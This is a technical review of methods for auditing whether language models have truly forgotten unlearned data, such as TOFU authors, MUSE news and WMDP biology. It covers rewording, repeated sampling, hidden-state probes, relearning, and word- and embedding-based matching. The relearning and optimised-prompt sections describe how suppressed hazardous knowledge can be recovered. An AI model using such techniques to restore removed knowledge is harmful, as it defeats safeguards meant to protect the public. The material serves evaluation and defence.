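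Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B reproduced 76% of the LPF facts in the worst case. Afterwards it still reproduced 32% with DPO, 12% with RMU and 6% with NPO. It reproduced none with JensUn, the researchers' own method, which trains the model to answer "No idea". Plain gradient ascent also reduced this to 0%, but only because it destroyed the model. To separate forgetting from damage, a judge compared each model's replies to ordinary requests with those of the original. A score of 0.5 means equal quality. JensUn scored 0.48, DPO 0.42, NPO 0.27 and gradient ascent 0.

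These models' unlearning data already included five rewordings of every question, though a different language model had written them. In a shorter run without those rewordings, the worst-case score exceeded the single-question score by up to 43 points (for RMU). Adding fill-in-the-blank versions and hints with the first letters of the answer raised no method's score by more than one point. More variations of that kind would probably reveal little more, although other kinds of test might. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) has since adopted the combination of rewordings, a judge and worst-case scoring in its evaluations.

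### Asking about more of the text

Rewording an audit's questions doesn't test for facts that none of them cover. MUSE, the benchmark built on BBC news and the Harry Potter books, uses 100 questions to test what a model knows of a whole corpus. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured how little of the text these questions cover and built LUCID, a tool that generates questions automatically.

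LUCID first uses an extraction model to turn the forget and retain texts into short facts, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It deletes every forget-set fact that also appears in the retain set. A language model then writes roughly four questions for each remaining fact, using the fact and its source passage. This produced 69,609 questions for the news articles and 111,855 for the books. By LUCID's measure, MUSE's questions cover 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books.

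Jiang and colleagues emphasise how many more remembered facts they found with LUCID than with MUSE. In the news model before unlearning, 4,688 answers to LUCID's questions contained every word of the reference, compared with 33 for MUSE. But LUCID has about 700 times as many questions, and the share of answers containing every word was lower, at 6.7% compared with 33%. The share of answers that entail the reference was higher, at 34% compared with 19%. The raw counts therefore don't show how much more sensitive the larger exam is.

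The change after unlearning is more informative. With a version of NPO that also limits drift on the retain set, the number of entailing answers fell by about two-thirds on MUSE's questions, from 19 to 6, but by only 9% on LUCID's, from 23,605 to 21,571. MUSE's smaller question set therefore made the unlearning look far more thorough. It is harder to say how much of the content survived, because Jiang and colleagues did not test a retrained model, which would also answer some of the questions correctly.

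LUCID also deletes facts that appear in both the forget set and the retain set, since the model is supposed to keep them. These duplicates make up about a third of the facts in each forget set. When Jiang and colleagues left them in, the news exam had 126,224 questions, and the same NPO model reproduced every word of the reference on 10.5% of them. Without the duplicates, the figure was 5.4%. Across the methods they tested, the duplicates raised average ROUGE scores by 20–26% and entailment scores by 32–35%. Higher scores make the model look as if it has forgotten less, so the duplicates lead to underestimating the effectiveness of unlearning, although Jiang and colleagues at one point describe this as overestimating it. The problem is severe for MUSE's book questions, which involve 2,922 extracted facts, only 473 of which are absent from the retain set.

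In a manual check of 100 passages from each corpus, LUCID's extracted facts were accurate 76% of the time for the news and 61% for the books, and the reference answers agreed with the passage 91% of the time for the news and 84% for the books. The deletion step also requires an exact match, so it misses shared facts that the extraction model worded differently in the two sets.

A graph of linked facts could also supply multi-step questions, which require the model to combine two facts to reach a third. Jiang and colleagues mentioned this but didn't test it. Such questions are worth testing because Wei and colleagues found that related facts can substantially undermine the removal of a fact, even when the model holds them with low confidence.

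### Asking the same question again

An auditor can also repeat one question without changing a word. Let $S_j$ be the score, from 0 to 1, that a detector gives to the $j$-th of $k$ randomly sampled answers. *Leak@k* defines its measure as the expected score of the most revealing one:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Suppose the detector gives only 0 or 1, and each answer leaks with probability $p$. Then leak@$k$ equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. If the model outputs "I don't know" to the question about the pump 99% of the time and the instruction the other 1%, greedy decoding returns the refusal every time. With sampling, the chance of seeing the instruction at least once is 1% for one answer and 72% for 128 answers.

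Taking the maximum of a single batch of $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate. *Leak@k* therefore draws $n = 200$ answers and averages over all possible batches of $k$. If $c$ of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Because a model writes one token at a time, a leak can depend on a single unlikely choice near the start. One MUSE question is about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, an unlearned model gave the digit 4 an average probability of about 18%. Once it had written the 4, it gave the final digit an average probability of 86%. These averages come from only two leaking answers, but they show how greedy decoding can choose a different first digit and miss a fact that the model could otherwise complete easily.

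Temperature controls how even the token probabilities are, and top-p restricts sampling to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with more attempts when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. This is presumably because so small a group often contains just one token, so sampling at a low top-p is effectively greedy decoding.

Averaging over samples also hides the problem. With greedy decoding, the NPO model leaked on 19% of TOFU's forget questions. When *Leak@k* sampled its answers instead, the model leaked in 10.7% of answers to the questions that had looked safe, and in 62.4% of answers to those it had leaked on under greedy decoding. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the average rose only to about 20%.

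The full TOFU results come from a test in which Llama-3.2-1B was trained to forget 20 authors, and an entailment model classified each answer as leaking or not. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that balances forgetting and retention differently.

| Model | Greedy answer | One sampled answer | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
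| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |

*Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail to forget. But the retrained model, which has never seen the authors, also "leaks" on 62% of the questions when given 128 tries, so most of the leaks counted at that point must be lucky guesses or detector errors. It is fairer to measure how far each method has moved the model from the original towards the retrained one. NPO covers 59% of that distance when judged by the greedy answer and 53% when judged by the best of 128, while GradDiff covers 18% and 19%. Measured this way, repeated sampling gives almost the same result as greedy decoding, and *Leak@k* itself notes that the ranking of methods hardly changes. The absolute figures would mean more for content that nobody can guess, such as a phone number, because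 a model that had never seen it would score close to zero.

On MUSE's news questions, NPO's score rose from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for the best of 128. The retrained model sometimes succeeds here too. When asked which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel in Poland, it gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, but that is a reasonable guess. It also produced the figure of 11,000 job cuts at Vodafone, which is much harder to guess and so may have been in the retain articles as well. Jiang and colleagues' count of shared facts makes this plausible.

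*Leak@k* used the biology questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test. RMU's multiple-choice accuracy rose with the number of attempts, but blind guessing among four options would succeed at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time. NPO stayed at 26% however many answers the researchers drew. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO chose it more than 90% of the time. Without options, NPO wrote gibberish and leaked nothing. A judge found that RMU leaked more as attempts increased under highly random sampling, but almost nothing when sampling was close to greedy. Written answers can reveal more than the chosen letter. In one case, RMU chose a wrong option, but its explanation still contained relevant knowledge.

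*Leak@k* also proposes a remedy, RULE, which samples the model's answers during unlearning, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and repeats the process. Combined with GradDiff, it kept the best-of-128 figure on TOFU to 4.1%. That is excellent if the owner wants the model not to give the forgotten answers, but it is far below the retrained model's 62.2%. The unlearned model is therefore avoiding correct answers that a model never trained on the forget set would sometimes give by chance.

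### Looking past the answers

Some tests don't use the model's written answers. The simplest measure how probable the model finds the removed text. Min-K%++, a refinement of the Min-K% Prob test, compares the log-probability of each token with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all the tokens that the model could have written there:

$$\text{score}(x_t) = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

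It then averages the lowest-scoring tokens of the text. A high result suggests that the model has seen the text before.

A membership test doesn't depend on how the model words its answer, but it still depends on how the reference is worded, because it scores one exact text. Through the squeezing effect, that text can become improbable while its paraphrase becomes more likely. Singh and colleagues left membership tests out of their main evaluation because the scores can change when someone merely rescales the model's outputs, and can differ between two wordings of the same answer.

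Hidden-state probes test for knowledge in a model's internal layers. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and an output layer converts the last layer's hidden state into scores for the next token. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new output layer, or probe, for each layer of several unlearned models and used it to generate answers directly from that layer's hidden states.

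Their explanation for what the probes might find starts from a property of the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Write $W$ for the matrix of the output layer and $v$ for a direction in the space of hidden states. If $Wv$ has nearly the same value for every token, the model can store information along $v$ without any visible effect on its output. For a piece of sensitive content $S$, hidden state $R$, output token $Z$ and context $C$, they derive the bounds

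$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another), $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for content $S$, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely those positions spread. The noise has variance $\tau^2$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how sensitive the output layer is to $v$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the hidden state can still contain a lot of information about $S$ even though the output contains none.

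The intuition is sound, but the two bounds measure different things, because only the bound on the output holds the context fixed. In the model described, the context completely determines the hidden state, so with the context fixed, the hidden state would reveal nothing further about $S$ either. The argument shows only that a model could hide content in this way, and experiments are needed to show whether real models do.

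In the experiments, the probes recovered more in most cases than the models' own answers revealed. One MUSE question asks when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005. According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, all the unlearned models reproduced almost no text from the news articles verbatim, yet probes at several layers recovered significant amounts. On WMDP, RMU had done well against simpler probes that only choose between options, but probes that write whole answers recovered a lot of the information.

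Each probe is trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so unless the split keeps whole authors together, a probe may learn about an author from some questions and use that to answer others. A full output layer has enough parameters to do this. Training the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set would check for this problem, but the probe results include no such control. The results are therefore decent evidence that some knowledge survives, but they don't reliably show how much.

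### Retraining for a few minutes

In a relearning test, the auditor trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the removed content returns. If the extra training contains none of the removed facts, a rapid recovery suggests that unlearning only suppressed them. Łucki and colleagues tested a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Further training on just five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning.

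Singh and colleagues ran two versions on their historical facts. One used 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the five events, and the other used the 400 retain questions on neighbouring topics. The figures are worst-case percentages of facts remembered.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated facts | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 51 |
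| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, trained twice as long | 1 | 3 | 3 |

KL-Div, like JensUn, trains the model towards a fixed refusal but uses a different loss. The column for unrelated facts is some of the best evidence in this literature, because a model can't learn who died first at Salem from general-knowledge questions, and the answers are too specific to guess. GradDiff must therefore have left much of the knowledge in place. The rewording test alone barely distinguished GradDiff from JensUn.

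Training on part of the forget set itself is a harsher test, but its results are harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues retrained a JensUn model on two of the five events and then asked about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000, so it recovered little beyond the facts it was retrained on. Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained models on a small part of MUSE's forget set. An NPO model's verbatim score rose from 0.3 to 41.5 in 75 steps, but a GradDiff model's rose from 22.5 to 73.2, exceeding the 56.3 measured before any unlearning. Recovered memory can't easily explain a score higher than the original model's, so the retraining probably taught the model some of the text, or at least how to do the test.

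### Tests that may supply the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on this possibility in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, even though it could not have known the answers beforehand. The questions evidently share patterns that make the right option easier to pick. An unlearned model that improves after training on retain questions might be learning the same patterns.

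The objection is strong for TOFU but weaker for some other relearning results. Łucki and colleagues used five examples, while Feng and colleagues used at least a hundred. Singh and colleagues used unrelated facts and open questions, which leave little room for shared patterns. The format of the retraining data also matters. When Feng and colleagues retrained WMDP models on either multiple-choice questions or plain text, recovery generally took fewer examples if the format matched that of the unlearning data. A relearning test may therefore fail only because the auditor chose the wrong format.

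Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55% by adding one optimised string of 100 tokens to every question. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, since picking one of four options takes two bits. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

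That calculation gives only the string's capacity. The researchers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the other 1,290. Feng and colleagues also made a string using a model that had memorised the test. This string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a prompt can insert knowledge, though the string may also have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. The result is ambiguous, so it supports their paper's title better than it supports that claim.

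Their point about scoring is easier to accept. An auditor can read a multiple-choice answer in at least two ways, by taking the most probable letter or by comparing the average log-probability of each option's full text:

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid \text{question and options}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid \text{question})$$

After relearning, the unlearned models returned to nearly their original accuracy when scored on the answer letters they chose, but not when scored on the text they wrote. The difference was clearest for NPO. With an optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% on the letters but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Since chance on this test is 25%, the model seems to have recovered some ability to choose the correct letter but little knowledge that a user could read in its output. This weakens Łucki and colleagues'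 headline numbers more than the worry about inserted knowledge does.

Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors state how much information a test could add, and report results for several answer formats. Rewording a question adds fairly little information, provided the new wording contains no hints. Sampling adds nothing to the model, though more attempts produce more lucky guesses. Probes and retraining on forget data are the most open to the objection that the test itself supplied the information. The natural remedy is to put a control model through the same procedure, as the Phi-1.5 experiment did.

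They also recommend a test in which the prompt is too short to hold the answer. The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a text $y$ by the length of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model produce it exactly:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If five tokens are enough to produce a passage of fifty, most of the passage must have come from the model. A high ratio after unlearning is therefore strong evidence of failure, but a low ratio is much weaker evidence of success. The test counts only exact reproduction, so a model that can only paraphrase the passage would pass.

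## Matching by shared words

Word-matching detectors count the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer. They are fast and need little compute, they always give the same score for the same two texts, and anyone can check the result by reading both. Most published unlearning results depend at least partly on them.

### Exact match and n-grams

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It works well for content with a single correct form, such as a phone number or a password. A looser version accepts any answer that contains the reference. Both fail when the same content can take two forms, such as "soccer" and "association football", an example from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*.

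Counting matching tokens one position at a time is less strict, but it also gives credit for predictable text. On MUSE's books, *Revisiting the Past* reports a score of 0.94 for a model trained on all the books and 0.54 for one trained only on the retain set. Many tokens in ordinary prose are easy to guess, so a score of 0.5 is very little evidence that a model was trained on the text.

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of overlap scores in 2004 for grading automatic summaries. With one reference, ROUGE-N is

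$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also appear in the answer}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

The reference sentence "The valve must be closed before the pump is started" has nine 2-grams. The true paraphrase, "Start the pump only after shutting the valve", contains two of them ("the pump" and "the valve") and scores 0.22. The false version, which replaces "closed" with "opened", contains seven and scores 0.78.

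Longer n-grams make accidental matches rarer, but they also make rewording harder to detect. With 3-grams, the paraphrase scores zero and the false sentence still scores 0.63. The reworded TOFU questions in *SAUL* averaged 0.205 on BLEU, less than half their ROUGE-L score. BLEU is a translation measure that combines n-grams of several lengths. Developers also use long n-grams to look for test questions in training data, where reworded questions are similarly hard to detect.

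### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L doesn't require the shared words to be consecutive. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference *X* of *m* words and an answer *Y* of *n* words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference that the answer recovers. Precision, *P*, is the share of the answer that comes from the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

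Lin argued for ROUGE-L using the sentence "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", because each shares one 2-gram with the original. ROUGE-L correctly ranks the first higher, at 0.75 to 0.5, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

With the pump sentence, the order comes out wrong. The reference has ten words.

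| Answer | LCS | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The valve must be opened before the pump is started." | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Near-verbatim: "The valve must be closed before starting the pump." | 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated: "The oil must be checked before the pump is started." | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase: "Start the pump only after shutting the valve." | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

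The paraphrase shares four words with the reference, counting "the" twice, but at most two of them appear in the same order. Reducing words to their stems, which Lin also tested, doesn't help, because "start" and "started" then match but are at opposite ends of their sentences.

No threshold on this score can fix the problem. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag the instruction about the oil, and one high enough not to flag the false sentence would miss both true ones. ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, so replacing "closed" with "opened" lowers the score by only a tenth.

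Most unlearning studies use recall alone. Ren and colleagues note that researchers seldom use precision, and *Decouple to Forget* (2026) still defines ROUGE-L as recall. The habit comes from summarisation contests, which weighted the F-score so heavily towards recall that precision hardly mattered. Recall makes sense in an audit because a long answer that includes the removed fact is still a leak. However, it doesn't penalise extra words, so "It is not true that the valve must be closed before the pump is started" gets a perfect 1.0. When the reference is short, matching unimportant words can also raise recall considerably. Singh and colleagues give an example of an answer that reached 0.5 this way.

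Low scores are just as hard to interpret because, as *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) notes, both gibberish and paraphrases can produce them. Comparing the score with a control model's helps only a little. In *Revisiting the Past*, the unlearning method UNDIAL lowered OLMo-2-7B's score on TOFU's forget questions to 0.39, close to the control's 0.37. But GPT-4o, as judge, rated the unlearned model's forgetting at 0.48 out of 1 and the control's at 0.99.

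### How long a match has to be

Research on whether models memorise books and articles uses word matching for a narrower purpose, to establish that a model has copied a particular text. The main risk there is that a match arises by chance.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. They then prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate a continuation.

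| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training passages | Exact matches, later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens, matches were about 24% as common on the later passages as on the training passages. The model can't have memorised the later passages, so an auditor who looked only at training text would mistake many matches on predictable text for memorisation. At 50 tokens, the later passages produced only one match, on a passage that turned out to be in the training data.

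They turn this comparison into a formal test. The auditor scores a passage *s*, for example by the probability that the model continues it exactly, and scores *N* control passages $W_i$ in the same way. Then

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}$$

If none of 99 controls scores as high as *s*, the p-value is 0.01. An auditor who claims memorisation only when the p-value is 0.01 or below will be wrong for at most 1% of unseen passages, provided that the controls are unseen and resemble the passages under test. The closest available match for an old novel may be a recent one by the same author, and for Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories no such recent work can exist.

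The test also protects against prompts that supply the answer. When the researchers told a model to repeat a passage, it reproduced old and new text at the same rate, so the test found no evidence of memory. Even a high adversarial compression ratio is weak evidence without a similar matched control. On Llama 2 13B, a search found prompts shorter than the text they produced for both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

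### Matching a whole book

Exact matching is too strict for long texts, where one changed comma can split a copied chapter in two. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use a procedure that tolerates small differences but still demands long matches:

1. A program splits the book and the model's output into words and finds the longest run they share. It then searches the text on either side of that run in the same way, which yields a list of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
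2. It joins neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in each text and the two gaps differ by at most one word.
3. It discards blocks with fewer than 20 matched words.
4. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, if the two gaps differ by at most three.
5. It discards blocks with fewer than 100 matched words.

The final score, near-verbatim recall, is the number of matched words in the surviving blocks divided by the number of words in the book. Words inside the gaps don't count as matched. For instance, a 150-word passage of *Frankenstein* with small formatting differences contributes 141 words.

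For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the score was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the scores can't be used to rank the models. Even 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, and the longest block from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words.

False alarms should be very rare, because a model is extremely unlikely to write a hundred words of a particular novel in the right order without having memorised them. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. The models failed to continue its opening, so the experiment ended before the matching stage. This result is reassuring about the experiment as a whole, but it doesn't measure how often the matching procedure raises a false alarm.

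Ahmed and colleagues openly accept that this caution causes many misses. The blocks must appear in the same order in both texts, so the score can leave out a chapter that the model reproduces in the wrong place. It can also leave out a copied passage if small changes break it into runs too short to pass the first filter.

Retold content scores zero. GPT-4.1 got 0% for *A Game of Thrones*, yet its output included a scene in which a tall, gaunt shadow emerges from the trees and a young knight dies fighting the Others. The novel describes the same shadow in much the same words, but the longest run shared by the two short extracts that Ahmed and colleagues print side by side is five words, "A shadow emerged from the". They report that such retellings of plots, themes and characters were frequent for every book and model, but did not measure how often they occurred. A score of 0% is the right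 answer to their question of whether the model can copy the book, but it would badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model had forgotten the story.

### Near-verbatim extraction risk

The block procedure needs text that a model has already written. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, instead estimate how likely a model is to write a near copy. They give it 50 tokens of a passage and treat the next 50, *s*, as the target. Their measure of difference is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The risk is the total probability of all continuations *v* within five edits of the target:

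$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v\,:\,\text{Lev}(v,s)\le 5} P(v \mid \text{first 50 tokens})$$

A passage counts as extractable if this total is at least 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand. The threshold comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to exact copies. It is stricter than it looks, because reaching it on a particular 50-token text requires a model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, and models seldom assign such high probabilities to text they haven't memorised.

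There are too many near copies to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from the target by no more than two substitutions. Sampling is possible, but a reliable estimate near the threshold takes about 100,000 answers per passage. The 2026 study instead uses beam search, which builds many continuations side by side. At each step, it extends the 20 most probable partial texts with each of their 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the best 20. The last step returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities, and the program adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the target. The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other near copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

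On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data, the share that counted as extractable depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Exact copies | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (one answer) | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For 5,000 later passages, the rates stayed near zero. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* qualified only when near copies counted, and 1,289 of those had zero probability of an exact copy. Many of the differences were trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after a dash, and that version alone had a probability of 78%.

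These experiments use ordinary models, but the measure would suit an unlearning audit because it would include any probability that had moved from the original text to slight variations of it. It would miss most heavier rewording, since five edits in 50 tokens is only a tenth of the text. Counted in words, the false pump sentence is one edit away from the ten-word reference, the near-verbatim one is three away and the paraphrase is nine. If a model altered every sentence of a passage as much as the near-verbatim example, the passage would already exceed the limit.

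### Accepting similar words

Soft pattern matching relaxes the requirement that words be identical. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, describe a search tool that represents each word by an embedding and accepts phrases whose words have similar embeddings in the same order. If $c_i$ is the similarity between the *i*-th words of two phrases, with 1 for identical words, the similarity of the phrases is

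$$1 - \log_\beta\left(1 + \sum_i \left(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \beta = 10^4$$

The score is close to the similarity of the worst-matching word pair, and other mismatches lower it slightly. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62, from word similarities of 0.63 and 0.85. The tool also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for informative words. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, so an auditor could compare an answer with a very large forget set without knowing which passage the answer might reproduce.

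Yoneda and colleagues tested the tool by searching a training corpus for benchmark questions. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its ten-token stretches had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft search flagged 36 more. They judged 29 of those 36 to be real matches. In 18 cases, the corpus contained nearly the same text, often with only a comma added. In the other 11, it contained the same problem with different numbers, such as two numbers that sum to 139 instead of 25.

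A match with changed numbers still matters when checking whether a test is fair, because the corpus may show how to solve the problem. In an unlearning audit, such a match would usually be a false alarm, because a manual with the wrong pressure or date doesn't contain the removed fact. By that standard, only half of the 36 extra matches would count. The study also doesn't establish how many reworded questions the search missed.

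The similarity scores have the same weakness. For the query "olympics gold medalist", the tool scores "olympics silver medalist" (84.8%) above "olympic gold medallist" (82.0%), even though only the second means the same as the query. It would probably also rate "opened" as close to "closed", because words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts.

Soft matching helps with paraphrases. On a paraphrase-detection test it scored 84.3, compared with 65.5 for exact search. But BM25, a standard search formula that ignores word order and similarity of meaning, scored 82.8. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that their tool compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It could match "shutting" with "closed", but the pump paraphrase also reverses the order of the valve and the pump, and the tool depends on word order.

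### What a match proves

A long match after unlearning is strong evidence that the model still holds the text, as long as neither the prompt nor the retain set contains the passage. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, exact 50-token matches were about 18 times as common for training passages as for later ones, so a single match multiplies the odds that the model trained on the passage by about 18.

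The absence of a match is very weak evidence that the model was not trained on a passage. The model failed to reproduce 99.26% of the training passages and 99.96% of the later ones, so a failure lowers the odds that it was trained on a passage by less than 1%. Many of the training passages probably left little trace in the model, but some memorised text is also too improbable to appear in any realistic number of answers. The same study compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a later book by the same author, and found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, though only 12.3% of it would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

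A publisher concerned only with copying can't rely on a score of zero. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that copyright infringement doesn't require an identical copy, because courts look for substantial similarity. A zero score is even less informative for an owner who wants the facts removed from the model.

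## Matching by meaning: embeddings, entailment and paraphrase classifiers

A detector that counts shared words ranks the false sentence about the pump above the true paraphrase, so no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the false sentence. Three other kinds of detector, embedding similarity, entailment models and paraphrase classifiers, are meant to compare meaning. All three are trained models, and their outputs can't be worked out by hand as ROUGE scores can. An auditor who uses them needs measured error rates, with misses and false alarms reported separately.

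### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Its developers train it on pairs of texts, so that the lists for related texts end up pointing in similar directions. To compare an answer with a reference, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

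The cosine is 1 if the two lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector flags the answer if the cosine reaches a threshold the auditor chose.

A crude embedding just counts how often each word occurs. The reference, "The valve must be closed before the pump is started", contains "the" twice and eight other words once. The false version, which replaces "closed" with "opened", has a cosine similarity of 11/12, or 0.92, with the reference. The paraphrase "Start the pump only after shutting the valve" has a cosine similarity of 6/√120, or 0.55. Like ROUGE-L, this embedding wrongly scores the false version above the paraphrase.

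A learned embedding should do better, because it can place "shutting" close to "closed". *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of cosine thresholds in software agents, compared small edits that reverse a sentence's meaning with complete rewrites that keep it. The reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original (words in both texts divided by words in either), and the rewrites about 6%. But across 20 sentences and nine set-ups, the rewrite moved the embedding further than the reversal in all 180 comparisons, between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far. By the same measure, the false pump sentence scores 80% and the paraphrase 23%, so the pump example is much like the pairs in the audit.

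When the audit compared reversals and rewrites with similar word overlap, the result mostly flipped, and reversing the meaning moved the embedding further than rewording it did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings do respond to meaning, but a large change of wording can outweigh a change of meaning. This sensitivity to meaning doesn't help an unlearning audit much, because the answers vary in how many words they share with the reference. An unlearned model may give a wrong answer in the reference's sentence pattern, as models do on TOFU, or a right answer in completely different words.

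Other tests gave similar but less dramatic results. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test in which a sentence should be much closer to one with a similar meaning than to its own negation. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the most similar pair of texts was a reference answer and the language model's conclusion, and the second most similar was the reference answer and its negation. This ranking was correct, but the gap between the two scores left little room for a threshold.

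*Sentence Smith* (2025) breaks the errors down by type of change: 29.17% for negation, 20.84% for swapped roles (who did what to whom) and about 9% for replacing a word with a more general one. According to the table's caption, these figures are how often each change confuses an embedding model, but the discussion treats the 9% as a share of all confusions. On either reading, negation confused the models more than swapped roles did, though many of them were moderately robust to negation.

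Embeddings make matching fast because an auditor can embed a large forget set once and then compare each new answer with all of it. They are therefore useful for finding passages that an answer might reproduce, even if another method has to decide whether it does.

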